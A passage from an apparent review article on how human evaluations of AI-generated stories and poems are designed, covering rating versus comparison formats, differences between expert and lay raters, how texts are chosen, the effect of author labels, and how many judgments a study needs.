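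Their alternative is to have people read several texts from each system and then estimate the chance, from 0 to 100 per cent, that one system is the better writer. Each reader decides how to weigh the good texts against the bad. Researchers average the estimates and test whether the average differs from 50 per cent. The method doesn't measure how much better one system is than the other.

To test it, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky had 90 crowd workers read stories by people and by four sizes of GPT-3 (ada, babbage, curie and davinci, from smallest to largest). Each worker read five stories from each source, answered five questions about which was the better writer, and then rated the first story from each source from 1 to 5. They expected each larger model to beat the next smaller one, people to beat ada, and people and davinci to be about equal.

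| Question: is the first better than the second? | Average estimate | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ada or human | 42.0% | −0.82 |
| Babbage or ada | 68.8% | +0.64 |
| Curie or babbage | 63.0% | +0.32 (not significant) |
| Davinci or curie | 57.5% | +0.24 (not significant) |
| Human or davinci | 54.4% (not significant) | −0.39 |

The estimates matched all five expectations and the ratings only two, but the comparison wasn't fair, because each estimate drew on ten stories and each difference in ratings on only two. A fairer test would have asked people to rate all the stories and averaged each person's five ratings per source. The ratings also put the four models in the expected order, although two of the gaps weren't significant. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky calculate that all their tests had statistical power close to 1 for effects of the observed size. That's hard to reconcile with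 the two nonsignificant gaps, which tests that powerful should almost always have detected.

The expected results are also questionable. Larger versions of GPT-3 probably did write better stories, but the expected tie between people and davinci rests on earlier evidence that readers couldn't tell their work apart. Readers who can't tell which text a person wrote may still prefer one of them. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also cut the human stories so that none was longer than the longest machine-written story for the same prompt. This may have removed some endings, in which case the higher ratings for davinci could be correct.

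The wording of the questions may have helped the new method. All three questions comparing two models named the larger one first, so any tendency to give high percentages would have pushed the answers in the expected direction. In a separate image experiment, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky found that people who gave contradictory estimates were reluctant to go below 50 per cent. They filtered out such people there but not in the story experiment. This kind of bias would also explain why people were more confident that babbage was better than ada (68.8 per cent) than that human writers were better than ada (58 per cent, if we reverse the question), even though the other answers place human writers above babbage.

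The theoretical objections to averaging don't depend on this experiment and are still good reasons to be careful with small differences. But the experiment doesn't show that ratings work worse than estimates when both are based on the same reading.

### The Finnish poems again

The format also seems to have changed the result in the Finnish dialect study. In *Automatic Dialect Adaptation in Finnish and its Effect on Perceived Creativity*, Hämäläinen, Partanen and colleagues (2020) used the six questions from 2012 for the ratings and six words for the side-by-side test. They converted each poem into three dialects, which changed word forms but not word choice or order.

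The table puts the closest questions from the two tests side by side.

| Rated from 1 to 5 | Standard | Dialects | Word linked to a version | Standard | Dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How good the language is | 3.51 | 2.58–2.87 | Fluent | 74% | 24% |
| Whether it evokes emotions | 2.94 | 2.67–2.86 | Emotive | 48% | 46% |
| How typical it is as a poem | 2.85 | 2.50–2.69 | Poem-like | 46% | 50% |
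| Not asked | – | – | Original | 40% | 60% |
| Not asked | – | – | Creative | 32% | 64% |

The two tests mostly agree on the questions they share. In both, standard Finnish did better on language and fluency, and slightly better on emotion. The only shared question on which this reversed was being like a poem, where the dialect versions led by 25 answers to 23. Dialect did clearly better on originality and creativity, which nobody rated in the first test. The contradiction is therefore probably due more to the criteria than to the format.

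The evidence for originality is also weak. Answers split 30 to 20, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The 32 to 16 split for creativity is more convincing.

The format could still have had an effect. The dialect stands out when readers see both versions, but someone who reads only the dialect version may just find the spelling strange. Hämäläinen and colleagues raise the possibility that having to pick one version introduces its own bias. They could test this by having one group rate the originality of single versions and another choose the more original version in each pair.

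### Comparing formats on the same criterion

Some recent studies keep the criterion the same, but none has people both rate and compare the same stories or poems in separate tests. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *EvolvR*, come close with the HANNA stories. They measured how well raters agreed on the scores of single stories and on the difference in score between two stories. Agreement on the differences was higher for five of the six criteria. It rose from 0.484 to 0.590 for coherence and from 0.504 to 0.567 for relevance, but by less than 0.01 for empathy and engagement, and fell slightly for complexity.

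Wang and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison gives a more consistent signal of people's preferences. However, they made the comparisons by subtracting existing ratings, not by asking people to choose between two stories. Subtraction cancels out a rater's general strictness or generosity, which could explain the greater consistency.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) reports a more direct test, but on images. Five people compared 612 pairs, with ties allowed, and also rated the images from 1 to 5. The researchers converted the ratings into wins, losses and ties for the same pairs, so that both methods had the same three possible outcomes. Agreement (kappa) was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings. This advantage is modest, and it could be larger or smaller for stories, which take much longer to read than images take to look at.

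Raters can also compare texts as they score them. In the study of incremental instructions, raters saw the two versions of each story side by side but scored them separately. Their agreement on structure was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20. Even so, the average scores favoured the stories written from complete instructions in 35 of 50 pairs, with five ties, and the overall difference was 0.53 points (95 per cent interval 0.31 to 0.74). Separate scores also let raters give both stories low marks, which they could not have done if they had only chosen between them.

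## How much does the result depend on who the raters are?

Different raters can produce opposite results. Lay readers often prefer AI writing to human writing, while literary experts usually prefer the human text. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno bring together studies with these conflicting results and argue that differences in taste explain much of the conflict.

In 2024, Porter and Machery had lay readers rate poems by ChatGPT 3.5 and by famous poets. The readers preferred ChatGPT's poems, even to Shakespeare's.

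Literary experts reached the opposite verdict on GPT-4 in the same year. *Pron vs Prompt* compared the model with the novelist Patricio Pron. Pron wrote 60 Spanish synopses of imaginary films, each about 600 words long, and GPT-4 wrote 120, half in Spanish and half in English. Six scholars, editors and writing teachers each rated 120 synopses without knowing who had written them, and GPT-4 rarely matched Pron.

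Other studies fall between these two or repeat one of them. Marco, Rello and Gonzalo (2025) had 68 business students rate 80-word film synopses, some from public film databases and some by a small language model. The students generally preferred the model's synopses, though they found the human ones slightly more creative. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked ten creative writing students to rate stories about a duel between a pterodactyl and the hero of John Kennedy Toole's *A Confederacy of Dunces*. Twelve language models wrote 60 of the stories, and people wrote five. The literary professionals who applied Chakrabarty and colleagues' 14 yes-or-no tests compared AI stories with fiction from *The New Yorker*.

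| Study | Human writers | Raters | Verdict, and how often raters favoured AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marco, Rello and Gonzalo | Ordinary writers | Business students | AI better (57.6%) |
| Porter and Machery | Famous poets | Lay readers | AI better |
| Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams | Writing students | Writing students | Mixed (23.0%) |
| *Pron vs Prompt* | One acclaimed novelist | Literary experts | Human better (13.1%) |
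| Chakrabarty and colleagues | *New Yorker* authors | Literary experts | Human better (2.2%) |

Except in the poetry study, the studies with more expert raters also used better human writers. So a business student who prefers a model's synopsis to a blurb from a film database doesn't necessarily disagree with a critic who prefers *The New Yorker* to GPT-4.

The percentages also depend on which models a study includes. In the pterodactyl study, GPT-4 had the highest average scores and beat the human writers on most qualities. The 23 per cent figure is low because it combines GPT-4 with 11 other models. The same raters would probably have favoured AI if they had read only GPT-4's stories.

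Lay readers don't always prefer AI text, either. HANNA's crowd workers rated the human stories highest, though the competing systems were weak.

### A model for each reader

*The Reader is the Metric* tries to explain the conflict by working out what each reader values. It uses HANNA and the four prose studies in the table, which together contain 1,471 stories and 101 readers. It starts from the idea that a reader's opinion of a story is a weighted sum of the story's features:

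opinion = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w₁₇ × feature 17

The weights, w, differ from reader to reader. One reader may care a lot about varied vocabulary and very little about sentence length. The researchers estimate these priorities in five steps:

1. They use software to measure 17 features of each story, including sentence length, range of vocabulary, mixture of topics and changes of mood. One feature is how predictable the words are to a language model, which they take as a sign of low originality.
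2. They add up each reader's scores for a story and rescale the totals so that her lowest becomes 0 and her highest becomes 1. If she gave three stories totals of 12, 18 and 24, these become 0, 0.5 and 1.
3. For every two stories that she scored differently, they subtract one story's features from the other's and record which story she preferred.
4. They train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to predict her preferences from these differences.
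5. They calculate how much each feature helps the forest make its predictions. This gives 17 numbers for each reader, and a clustering program sorts the readers into two groups with similar numbers.

The random forests predicted preferences better than a simpler method based on a weighted sum. This suggests that the features interact. For example, long sentences might bother a reader only when the vocabulary is also difficult.

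Most of the business students and HANNA's crowd workers ended up in one group, and most of the literary experts in the other. The writing students were split between the two. For the mainly lay group, the important features included sentence structure, vocabulary and readability. For the mainly expert group, they included the mixture of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical devices and mood. The researchers call the first kind of reader "surface-focused" and the second "holistic".

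The clustering program had no information about who was an expert, but its groups may match the readers' backgrounds only because it separated the studies. Each of the five studies recruited its own readers, and none had both lay readers and literary professionals rate the same stories. The business students read 80-word synopses, while the professionals read texts of 600 words or more. An 80-word synopsis has little room for a change of topic or an interesting sentence rhythm, so these features could hardly have mattered to the students, whatever their tastes.

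The studies also used different rating scales, ranging from 14 yes-or-no questions to a ten-point scale. (*The Reader is the Metric* lists a seven-point scale for the Pron study, while *Pron vs Prompt* describes one from 0 to 3.) Rescaling each reader's totals gives them the same range, but a count of passed tests is still a different kind of judgment from a sum of ratings.

A feature can also predict a preference without being the reason for it. GPT-4's synopses were much more cheerful than Pron's, with an average sentiment score of 0.78 against 0.05. Suppose a critic preferred Pron entirely because of his plots. The forest doesn't measure plot, but it could still predict most of her choices by picking the gloomier text, which would make mood look like one of her priorities. The researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish causes and suggest experiments that change one feature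 at a time.

The 17 features leave out a great deal, including allusions to other books, how a story is framed and whether it holds the reader's attention. The "holistic" label is therefore based on features that software can count. Only 13 of the 101 readers are literary professionals, while 68 are business students. It's plausible that experts and lay readers have different priorities, but a convincing test would need both groups to read the same texts.

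### Crowd workers and English teachers

Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, had crowd workers and English teachers rate the same stories. They took 200 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with a Reddit user's story, and had GPT-2 write stories for the same prompts. They cut all the stories to at most 150 words. Three people rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, coherence, relevance to the prompt and likability.

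The crowd workers had good records on Amazon Mechanical Turk and were in English-speaking countries. Separate groups rated the human stories on three different days, and another group rated GPT-2's. A further group rated the human and GPT-2 stories for each prompt side by side. Three teachers qualified to teach English to speakers of other languages rated the human stories first and GPT-2's a week later. Nobody told them that a machine had written the second set.

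| Raters | Coherence: human | Coherence: GPT-2 | Relevance: human | Relevance: GPT-2 | Likability: human | Likability: GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, separately | 3.92–4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46–3.71 | 3.44 | 3.37–3.73 | 3.42 |
| Crowd workers, side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 | 3.48 | 2.99 |
| Teachers, separately | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 | 3.69 | 2.96 |

The top row shows the ranges across the three days. A researcher who used only the first day's ratings would have found GPT-2's stories slightly more likable than the human ones (3.42 to 3.37), while one who used only the second day's would have found them less likable by a wider margin (3.42 to 3.73). The stories, questions and entry requirements were the same each day, and only the workers differed, because nobody could take part twice.

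The teachers clearly preferred the human stories on everything except grammar, where GPT-2 did just as well. Their expertise may not be the only reason, because the same three teachers read all 400 stories and could judge GPT-2's against the 200 human ones they had already seen. They said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on how to use the scale, and most crowd workers rated only one or two. When crowd workers saw both stories for a prompt, they too preferred the human ones, though by smaller margins than the teachers. Lack of comparison therefore seems to explain a good part of the crowd workers' failure to prefer the human stories when they rated stories separately.

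Carelessness explains some of the rest. Karpinska and colleagues calculated how long each worker spent on a story, because the platform overstates the time when people open several tasks at once. One worker typically took 13 seconds to read a story and answer four questions. Across the experiments, about 42 per cent of the ratings came from workers who typically took less than 40 seconds. Excluding these workers raises the second day's average coherence rating for human-written stories from 3.92 to 4.33, almost the same as the teachers' 4.38.

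For human-written stories, the teachers didn't agree with one another much more than the crowd workers did. Their Krippendorff's alpha for coherence was 0.14, the same as the crowd workers' on the first day. The big difference was in the relevance ratings for GPT-2's stories, where the teachers' alpha was 0.54 and the crowd workers' was 0.10. GPT-2's stories often drifted from the prompt within a few sentences, which is easy to see when reading both. In neither group did the raters agree with one another about likability.

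Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 of their most divergent ratings. In about a fifth of the cases, one of them no longer agreed with her own earlier rating. Some disagreements came from missing background knowledge, and others from slang that suited the story but broke the rules of grammar. They eventually agreed on 80 per cent of the cases and attributed the rest to differences in strictness. When the experiment was repeated with three certified teachers from a freelance website, they also favoured the human stories, so the result doesn't depend on the original three teachers.

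### Readers who know the story

Some raters have an advantage unrelated to literary training. In *STORIUM*, Akoury, Wang and colleagues (2020) added a version of GPT-2 to a website where people write long stories together. Writers could ask the program for the next few sentences, edit them and rate the suggestion. Crowd workers also rated 100 suggestions from each of two settings of the program, with three workers per suggestion.

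The writers and the crowd workers gave similar ratings for likability but disagreed about relevance. In one setting, the writers' average relevance rating was 2.55 and the crowd workers' was 3.32. The writers knew what had happened in their own stories, while the crowd workers saw only an extract, and the time they took suggests that most of them didn't read it. When Akoury and colleagues removed the extract and the relevance question, the new crowd workers agreed much more about fluency, with kappa rising from 0.17 to 0.46 in the same setting. Agreement about likability remained low, at 0.12.

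In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) tested whether a short training session improves lay raters' judgements of stories, news articles and recipes. Each crowd worker read five texts and said whether a person or a machine had written each one. Untrained workers were right about 62 per cent of the time when the machine stories were by GPT-2, but only 48 per cent when they were by GPT-3, no better than guessing. One rater was sure that a person had written GPT-3's story about a homesick pirate, reasoning that a machine wouldn't understand his wish to be with his wife and son.

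Clark and colleagues then gave new groups one of three kinds of training before they judged GPT-3:

| Training | Accuracy on stories | Accuracy on all texts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 50% |
| Advice on what to look for | 50% | 52% |
| Three practice texts, with answers | 57% | 55% |
| Three practice pairs, with answers | 56% | 53% |

Only the practice texts led to a significant improvement overall, and the improvement for stories alone wasn't significant. Raters with this training paid more attention to what the texts said. Half of the reasons they gave concerned content, compared with a quarter for untrained raters. But agreement among raters remained close to zero, with an alpha of at most 0.11 for any group.

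This is weak evidence against training raters to judge quality, because the task was to identify the author and the training included only three examples. All three experiments also used old models. GPT-2's text drifted off its subject so quickly that attentive readers had an easy reason to mark it down, and GPT-3 is several generations old. Hurried raters, unfamiliar scales and missing context could affect a study of any model, but the size of the gap between teachers and crowd workers is probably different for current models.

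### When experts change their minds

In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) asked trained writers and lay readers to judge the same texts from more capable models. The 28 experts were one person with a PhD in English and 27 writers who had, or were studying for, a postgraduate Master of Fine Arts (MFA) in creative writing. The 131 lay judges were college-educated people from the United States and Britain, recruited through the online platform Prolific.

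The experts first wrote excerpts of 200 to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Ernest Hemingway. For each excerpt, they received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the content. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

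Judges then saw a human excerpt and an AI excerpt with the same content, without knowing which was which. They chose the better-written one and, in a separate task, the one closer in style to the author's original. Three experts and five lay judges decided each pair by majority vote, and no expert judged her own work. The table shows how often the AI excerpt won.

| Judges and question | Prompted models (150 pairs) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o (90 pairs) |
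|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Lay judges, writing quality | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Experts, closeness of style | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Lay judges, closeness of style | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The choice of raters heavily affects the results for the prompted models but hardly affects those for the fine-tuned model, where the remaining difference between the rater groups isn't significant. However, 90 pairs are too few to rule out a gap of up to about 20 percentage points in writing quality.

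The experts' earlier preference for human writing therefore depended on the kind of machine text they were shown. Chakrabarty and Dhillon suggest that fine-tuning removed the clichés, awkward phrases and ornate language by which experts had recognised AI text. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the prompted excerpts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned ones came only from GPT-4o and covered 30. But before fine-tuning, experts had preferred GPT-4o's excerpts in only 12 per cent of its pairs, so the choice of model doesn't explain the improvement.

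The paper's abstract describes the lay judges as consistently preferring AI writing, which is too strong. They chose the prompted models' excerpts in 84 of 150 pairs, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in six. They slightly favoured the human writers for closeness of style, and clearly preferred AI writing only after the models were fine-tuned.

Majority voting also makes preferences look stronger than they are. If each judge independently has a 60 per cent chance of choosing the AI excerpt, a panel of three will choose it 65 per cent of the time and a panel of five 68 per cent. The lay judges' 68.9 per cent could therefore come from individual judges who chose the AI excerpt only about 60 per cent of the time.

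The experts agreed with one another far more than the lay judges did. Kappa for writing quality was 0.41 to 0.67 among experts and 0.07 to 0.22 among lay judges. The experts also gave longer reasons (an average of 126 words, against 79) and more often referred to particular lines, images or the narrator's point of view. Lay judges tended to praise writing that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained about unbearably long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for writing long sentences. These preferences only partly match the lay profile in *The Reader is the Metric*. The business students in that study also favoured readable synopses, but the AI synopses they preferred had longer sentences than the human ones.

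Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that recruiting experts is important for such complex judgments. That makes sense for a team that wants consistent answers from a small panel. But most of these experts had the same kind of training, and several doubted that it encourages variety. In interviews after the experiment, one said that an MFA pushes people to write in a very specific way, and another compared the programmes' homogenising influence to that of AI. Their agreement may partly reflect what American writing programmes teach. Critics from another tradition might agree with one another just as well but choose different winners.

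The judges also read only short imitations with the content already decided, so the results are weak evidence about tasks such as inventing a plot or sustaining a novel. Because the prompted models date from 2024, the experts' strong preference for human writing is a poor guide to how they would judge the models of late 2026.

### Culture, age and language

Raters who share the label "lay" or "expert" may differ in many other ways, which can affect how they respond to a joke. *The Iron(ic) Melting Pot* (Loakman, Maladry and Lin, 2023) gives the example of someone who is surprised to learn that a thing can be "80% halal". Readers will only see that the surprise is ironic if they know that food is normally either halal or not. A joke about Donald Trump may fail with a reader who doesn't follow American politics, or with one who voted for him.

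They also cite research suggesting that older people find it harder to recognise sarcasm, and that people of different generations and nationalities disagree about what is ironic even when they speak the same language. These studies are mostly about recognising or using irony, so they don't show how much ratings of generated jokes would change with different raters.

Published evaluations can't provide that figure either, because researchers rarely describe their raters. Loakman and colleagues reviewed 17 papers from 2018 to 2023 that had people judge generated humour, irony or sarcasm. Only seven gave any demographic information. Four mentioned language ability and four mentioned location or nationality, but none gave the raters' age, gender or social class. One paper said its raters all lived in a certain country but didn't name it. All 12 papers that explained how they found their raters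 used crowdsourcing platforms.

Karpinska and colleagues measured this for stories by repeating their test of the human stories with crowd workers from countries where English is not the main language. These workers rated coherence 3.45 on average, 0.47 to 0.66 points lower than the three groups from English-speaking countries. That gap is roughly as large as the one the teachers saw between human stories and GPT-2's (0.65). Language ability is the obvious explanation, but the workers' agreement was also close to zero, so some may have answered carelessly.

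### Does expertise matter for poetry?

The evidence on poetry is less settled. Researchers have cited *Incorporating Novelty, Meaning, Reaction and Craft Into Computational Poetry* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2017) against the idea that experts judge poems differently from other people. The paper reports a negative result from an attempt to build those four qualities into computer-generated poems. This is a limited basis for a general claim about readers, because experts and other readers could rate generated poems similarly and still disagree about Shakespeare.

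In an earlier paper, *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015) asked non-experts to judge human poetry using several leading methods for evaluating computer poems. Whichever method they used, the judges preferred poems by novices to poems by professionals. Lamb and colleagues conclude that non-experts are very poor at evaluating creativity, which assumes that the professionals' poems were more creative.

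Humans wrote all of these poems, so the preference can't have been for AI writing. Porter and Machery's readers may have preferred ChatGPT's poems to Shakespeare's for a similar reason, perhaps because they were easier to understand. If so, they might also have preferred a human beginner's poems to Shakespeare's, and an experiment that included beginners' poems could test this.

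## How do the choice and presentation of the texts change the result?

Researchers choose which human and machine texts to compare, what raters see beside each text, and what raters know about its author, and any of these choices can change whether the human or the machine wins. For example, if non-experts prefer beginners' poems to Shakespeare's, a program has a better chance against Shakespeare than against a beginner.

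### The best of five

Suppose a program and a person write poems that are equally good on average and equally uneven. A researcher takes one of the person's poems at random but picks the best of five by the program. Each of the six poems is equally likely to be the best, so the program's poem is better than the person's five times out of six. If the researcher picks the best of 20, it is better about 95 per cent of the time. In practice the advantage is smaller, because readers don't all share the researcher's taste.

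Experiments with poems had similar results. Köbis and Mossink found that readers couldn't tell an AI poem from a human one if a person had picked the best of the AI's attempts, but could if the poem was chosen at random. Hitsuwari and colleagues found that readers rated haiku made by AI with human help higher than haiku by humans or AI alone.

Human texts have usually been selected too. Literary magazine editors reject most of the stories they receive, so a single unedited AI story starts at a disadvantage against a published one. Researchers should report how they chose both the human and the AI texts.

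Even when nobody picks the best output, the way researchers obtain the texts can also change the winner. *Empathy Toward Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Experiences and the Role of Transparency* compares how much people empathised with personal stories by humans and by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's story scored lower, 3.83 against 4.01, when the researchers retrieved it from an existing collection. It scored higher, 4.30 against 3.96, when ChatGPT wrote a new story based on the reader's own. When the researchers also revealed who or what had written each story, the scores for the new story were 4.02 against 3.93, and the difference was no longer significant. The study measured empathy rather than literary quality, but a poem about the reader's own life probably has a similar advantage over a better poem about someone else's.

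### One style or thirty

A program may be good at one kind of text and bad at another, so the number and choice of prompts also matter. For *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from Barbara Wright's English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells a trivial quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. They had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in the same 30 styles. Each of 556 people saw five pairs and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the style.

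Among 31 readers who saw the correct author labels, 19 preferred GPT-4's science-fiction version to Queneau's. Only 12 of 31 preferred its lipogram, a text that was supposed to avoid the letter "e" but used it nine times. If the study had used only one of these prompts, the winner would have depended on which one. With so few readers, some of the gap may be chance.

Haverals and Martin also left out Queneau's most experimental exercises, which scramble the text until it is hard to follow. That is reasonable if people have to read the results, but it means the 55 per cent who preferred GPT-4 without being told who wrote each text were judging the more readable part of the book.

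### Length and the human opponent

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence ran an informal test on his blog, where readers rated eight short stories. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories over one by my favorite author* puts their length at about 350 words and calls the human writers award-winning. Lawrence (2025) reports that the AI stories scored higher on average and that one of them came first. He says the test wasn't rigorous.

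The human writers were skilled, but the length may have favored the AI. Novelists are often known for plots and characters that develop over hundreds of pages, and 350 words leave little room for either. The result is some evidence about very short fantasy stories but almost none about novels. Measuring the effect of length would require commissioning short and long stories from the same writers and models and checking whether the winner changed.

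The closest measurement of the effect of length comes from questionnaire answers. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* reports that people correctly identified the author of 76 per cent of texts, and that the odds of a correct answer fell by 6.1 per cent for each additional word. At that rate, ten extra words would nearly halve the odds, and readers of a 350-word story would almost always be wrong, so the figure can't apply to stories. It is still a reason not to assume that longer texts make the author easier to identify.

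### Neighbours, order and context

A mediocre poem looks better after three terrible ones, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Survey researchers have long known that earlier items can change the answers to later ones. There is less evidence on creative text, but crowd workers did rate GPT-2's stories lower when they saw human stories alongside them.

Evaluations usually present texts in random order so that no story always follows the worst one. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, each rater saw six stories from a pool of 293, one at a time and in random order. The pool as a whole still influences the ratings, so a 4 from someone who has read mostly weak stories may indicate lower quality than a 4 from someone who has read mostly strong ones.

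If raters read the texts in separate blocks, the first block can also set their standard for the second. Karpinska and colleagues could have measured this effect on their English teachers by having a second group read GPT-2's stories before the human ones. Mixing the texts avoids this problem but makes differences between the two sources easier to notice, and raters may start guessing which texts a machine wrote.

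Raters can also lack information they need to judge a text. A lipogram, which avoids a chosen letter, reads like an awkwardly phrased story to someone who doesn't know the rule. Raters who see only an extract from a longer story have the same problem. In the STORIUM study, for example, the writers and the crowd workers disagreed about relevance.

The evidence for fatigue comes mainly from general survey research, which finds that people hurry and repeat the same answer towards the end of long questionnaires. Haverals and Martin limited each person to five pairs to prevent fatigue, but didn't test whether a longer session would have changed the choices. Any team that randomises the order of the texts can easily check for fatigue by comparing the ratings a text gets early in the session with those it gets late.

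Haverals and Martin's readers took about 116 seconds to decide when the texts had no author labels and about 90 seconds when they did. The labels may have given them a shortcut. If so, raters in a hurry could rely on labels even more, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the time allowed.

### What raters believe about the author

Leaving out the author's name doesn't make every reader neutral, because people still form a view of who wrote the text. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that 39 per cent of people who read an unlabelled political message thought a person had written it, 31 per cent thought AI had, and the rest were unsure. Lawrence's readers had particular reason to be suspicious, because his quiz asked them to rate each story and guess whether it was by AI.

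Haverals and Martin kept any mention of AI out of the task for one group of readers. They gave a second group the correct authors and a third group the authors the wrong way round:

| What readers saw | Share who chose GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|
| No authors | 55.3% |
| Correct authors | 47.8% |
| Authors swapped | 61.5% |

Readers preferred GPT-4's passages when they saw no labels, and were split roughly evenly when the labels were correct. Haverals and Martin measure bias as the difference between the two labelled groups, which was 13.7 percentage points in favour of whichever passage carried the human label. That label also named Queneau, so some of this difference may reflect respect for a famous writer. The researchers repeated the experiment with neutral labels such as "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only with language models as judges.

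The lipogram was an exception: its share fell from 12 of 31 readers when it was correctly labelled to 6 of 33 when it was labelled as Queneau's. Readers may rely less on the author when they can check a rule themselves, though these numbers are too small to be sure.

The language models reacted more strongly to the labels. As judges of the same pairs, 13 models chose GPT-4's passage 49.4 per cent of the time without labels, 29.8 per cent with correct labels and 64.1 per cent with swapped ones, a bias of 34.3 points. In a second study, 14 models wrote versions of all 30 exercises and judged one another's work against Queneau's. The bias was 25.8 points, and swapping the labels reversed the judge's choice in about a third of cases. The labels also changed the reasons given. Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction words when the labels were correct, but dismissed the same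 words as excessive when the labels were swapped. Leaving out the author's name is a simple remedy with an LLM judge, but human raters can still form suspicions about who or what wrote an unlabelled text.

### Bot or not

In their 2026 experiment *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University varied both who wrote a story and who readers thought had written it.

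Reason Why's *La paradoja de la escritura con IA* describes the design. Sears and Weisberg took three human stories from literary magazines and collections and had ChatGPT 4.0 write three with similar themes, all about 1,000 words long. Each of 1,682 American adults read one story. The experimenters told some readers the true author and others a false one. Readers then rated the story's quality and how absorbing it was, the latter on a scale from −3 to 3:

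| Stories | Average absorption |
|---|---|
| By ChatGPT | 1.42 |
| By a person | 1.00 |
| Labelled as by a person | 1.32 |
| Labelled as by AI | 1.10 |

ChatGPT's stories led by 0.42 points, and the human label added 0.22. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line with readers' tastes* (2026) reports ChatGPT's lead as 6 per cent for quality and 8 per cent for engagement. The 8 per cent matches the averages above if the scale is renumbered from 1 to 7, which changes them from 1.42 and 1.00 to 5.42 and 5.00. With the original numbering, the same lead would be 42 per cent. Because the percentage depends on how the scale is numbered, the difference in points is safer to quote.

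The experimenters named an author to every reader, truthfully or not, so both articles are misleading when they say that readers preferred ChatGPT's stories when they didn't know the author. Without an unlabelled group, it is also impossible to tell whether the human label raised the ratings, the AI label lowered them, or both. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI-Generated Stories Beat Human-Written Ones on Quality Ratings, Study Finds*, people with a more positive view of AI tended to give higher ratings to stories labelled as AI.

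In two follow-up experiments, 905 other people each read a human story and a ChatGPT story on the same theme and said which was human. They were right about 40 per cent of the time in one experiment and 52 per cent in the other. The 52 per cent looks like guessing, but with more than 400 people, guessing would almost never produce a result as low as 40 per cent. Most readers in that experiment seem to have noticed a difference between the stories and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

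The result for labels is firmer than the result for authors because the same story carried both labels, so differences in story quality can't explain the effect. Other experiments found the same effect. PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* describes 16 experiments with 27,491 participants in total. In the first five, an AI label lowered ratings for both poems and stories, regardless of the narrator's perspective or the emotional tone, and even when the characters were aliens or robots. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) reports the same penalty whether or not the label was true.

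A lower rating may not mean that people would stop reading. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people assess a story labelled as written by a human or by AI, then state how much they would pay and how much work they would do to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments but not the amount of money or work they would put in. A publisher that has to disclose its use of AI should therefore test its stories with the label shown and look at what readers do as well as how they rate the stories.

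### 194 judgments

All these comparisons also need enough judgments. Suppose readers choose between a story by an old program and one by a new program, and 60 per cent of all possible readers would prefer the new one. A small sample could easily split evenly. Researchers usually want 80 per cent power, meaning an 80 per cent chance of detecting the preference if it exists, and a 5 per cent risk of finding one if it doesn't. The number of judgments they need is

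n = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. The denominator is the square of the difference to be detected, so halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. Detecting a preference of 55 per cent requires about 780 judgments.

The formula assumes that the judgments are independent, like tosses of separate coins. Ten choices by one rater aren't independent, because she may like plain prose every time. Fifty people's choices between the same two stories aren't either, because one story may simply have a better ending. The design effect measures how much information this costs:

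design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of judgments in each group (per rater or per pair of stories), and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the judgments within a group are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than judgments from different groups and 1 if they are all the same. Dividing the total number of judgments by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent judgments. The table assumes that ρ is 0.1 and that each study collects 200 judgments.

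| Study | m | Design effect | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 raters judge one pair each, all different | 1 | 1.0 | 200 |
| 20 raters judge ten pairs each, all different | 10 | 1.9 | 105 |
| 200 raters judge one pair each, from a set of four | 50 | 5.9 | 34 |

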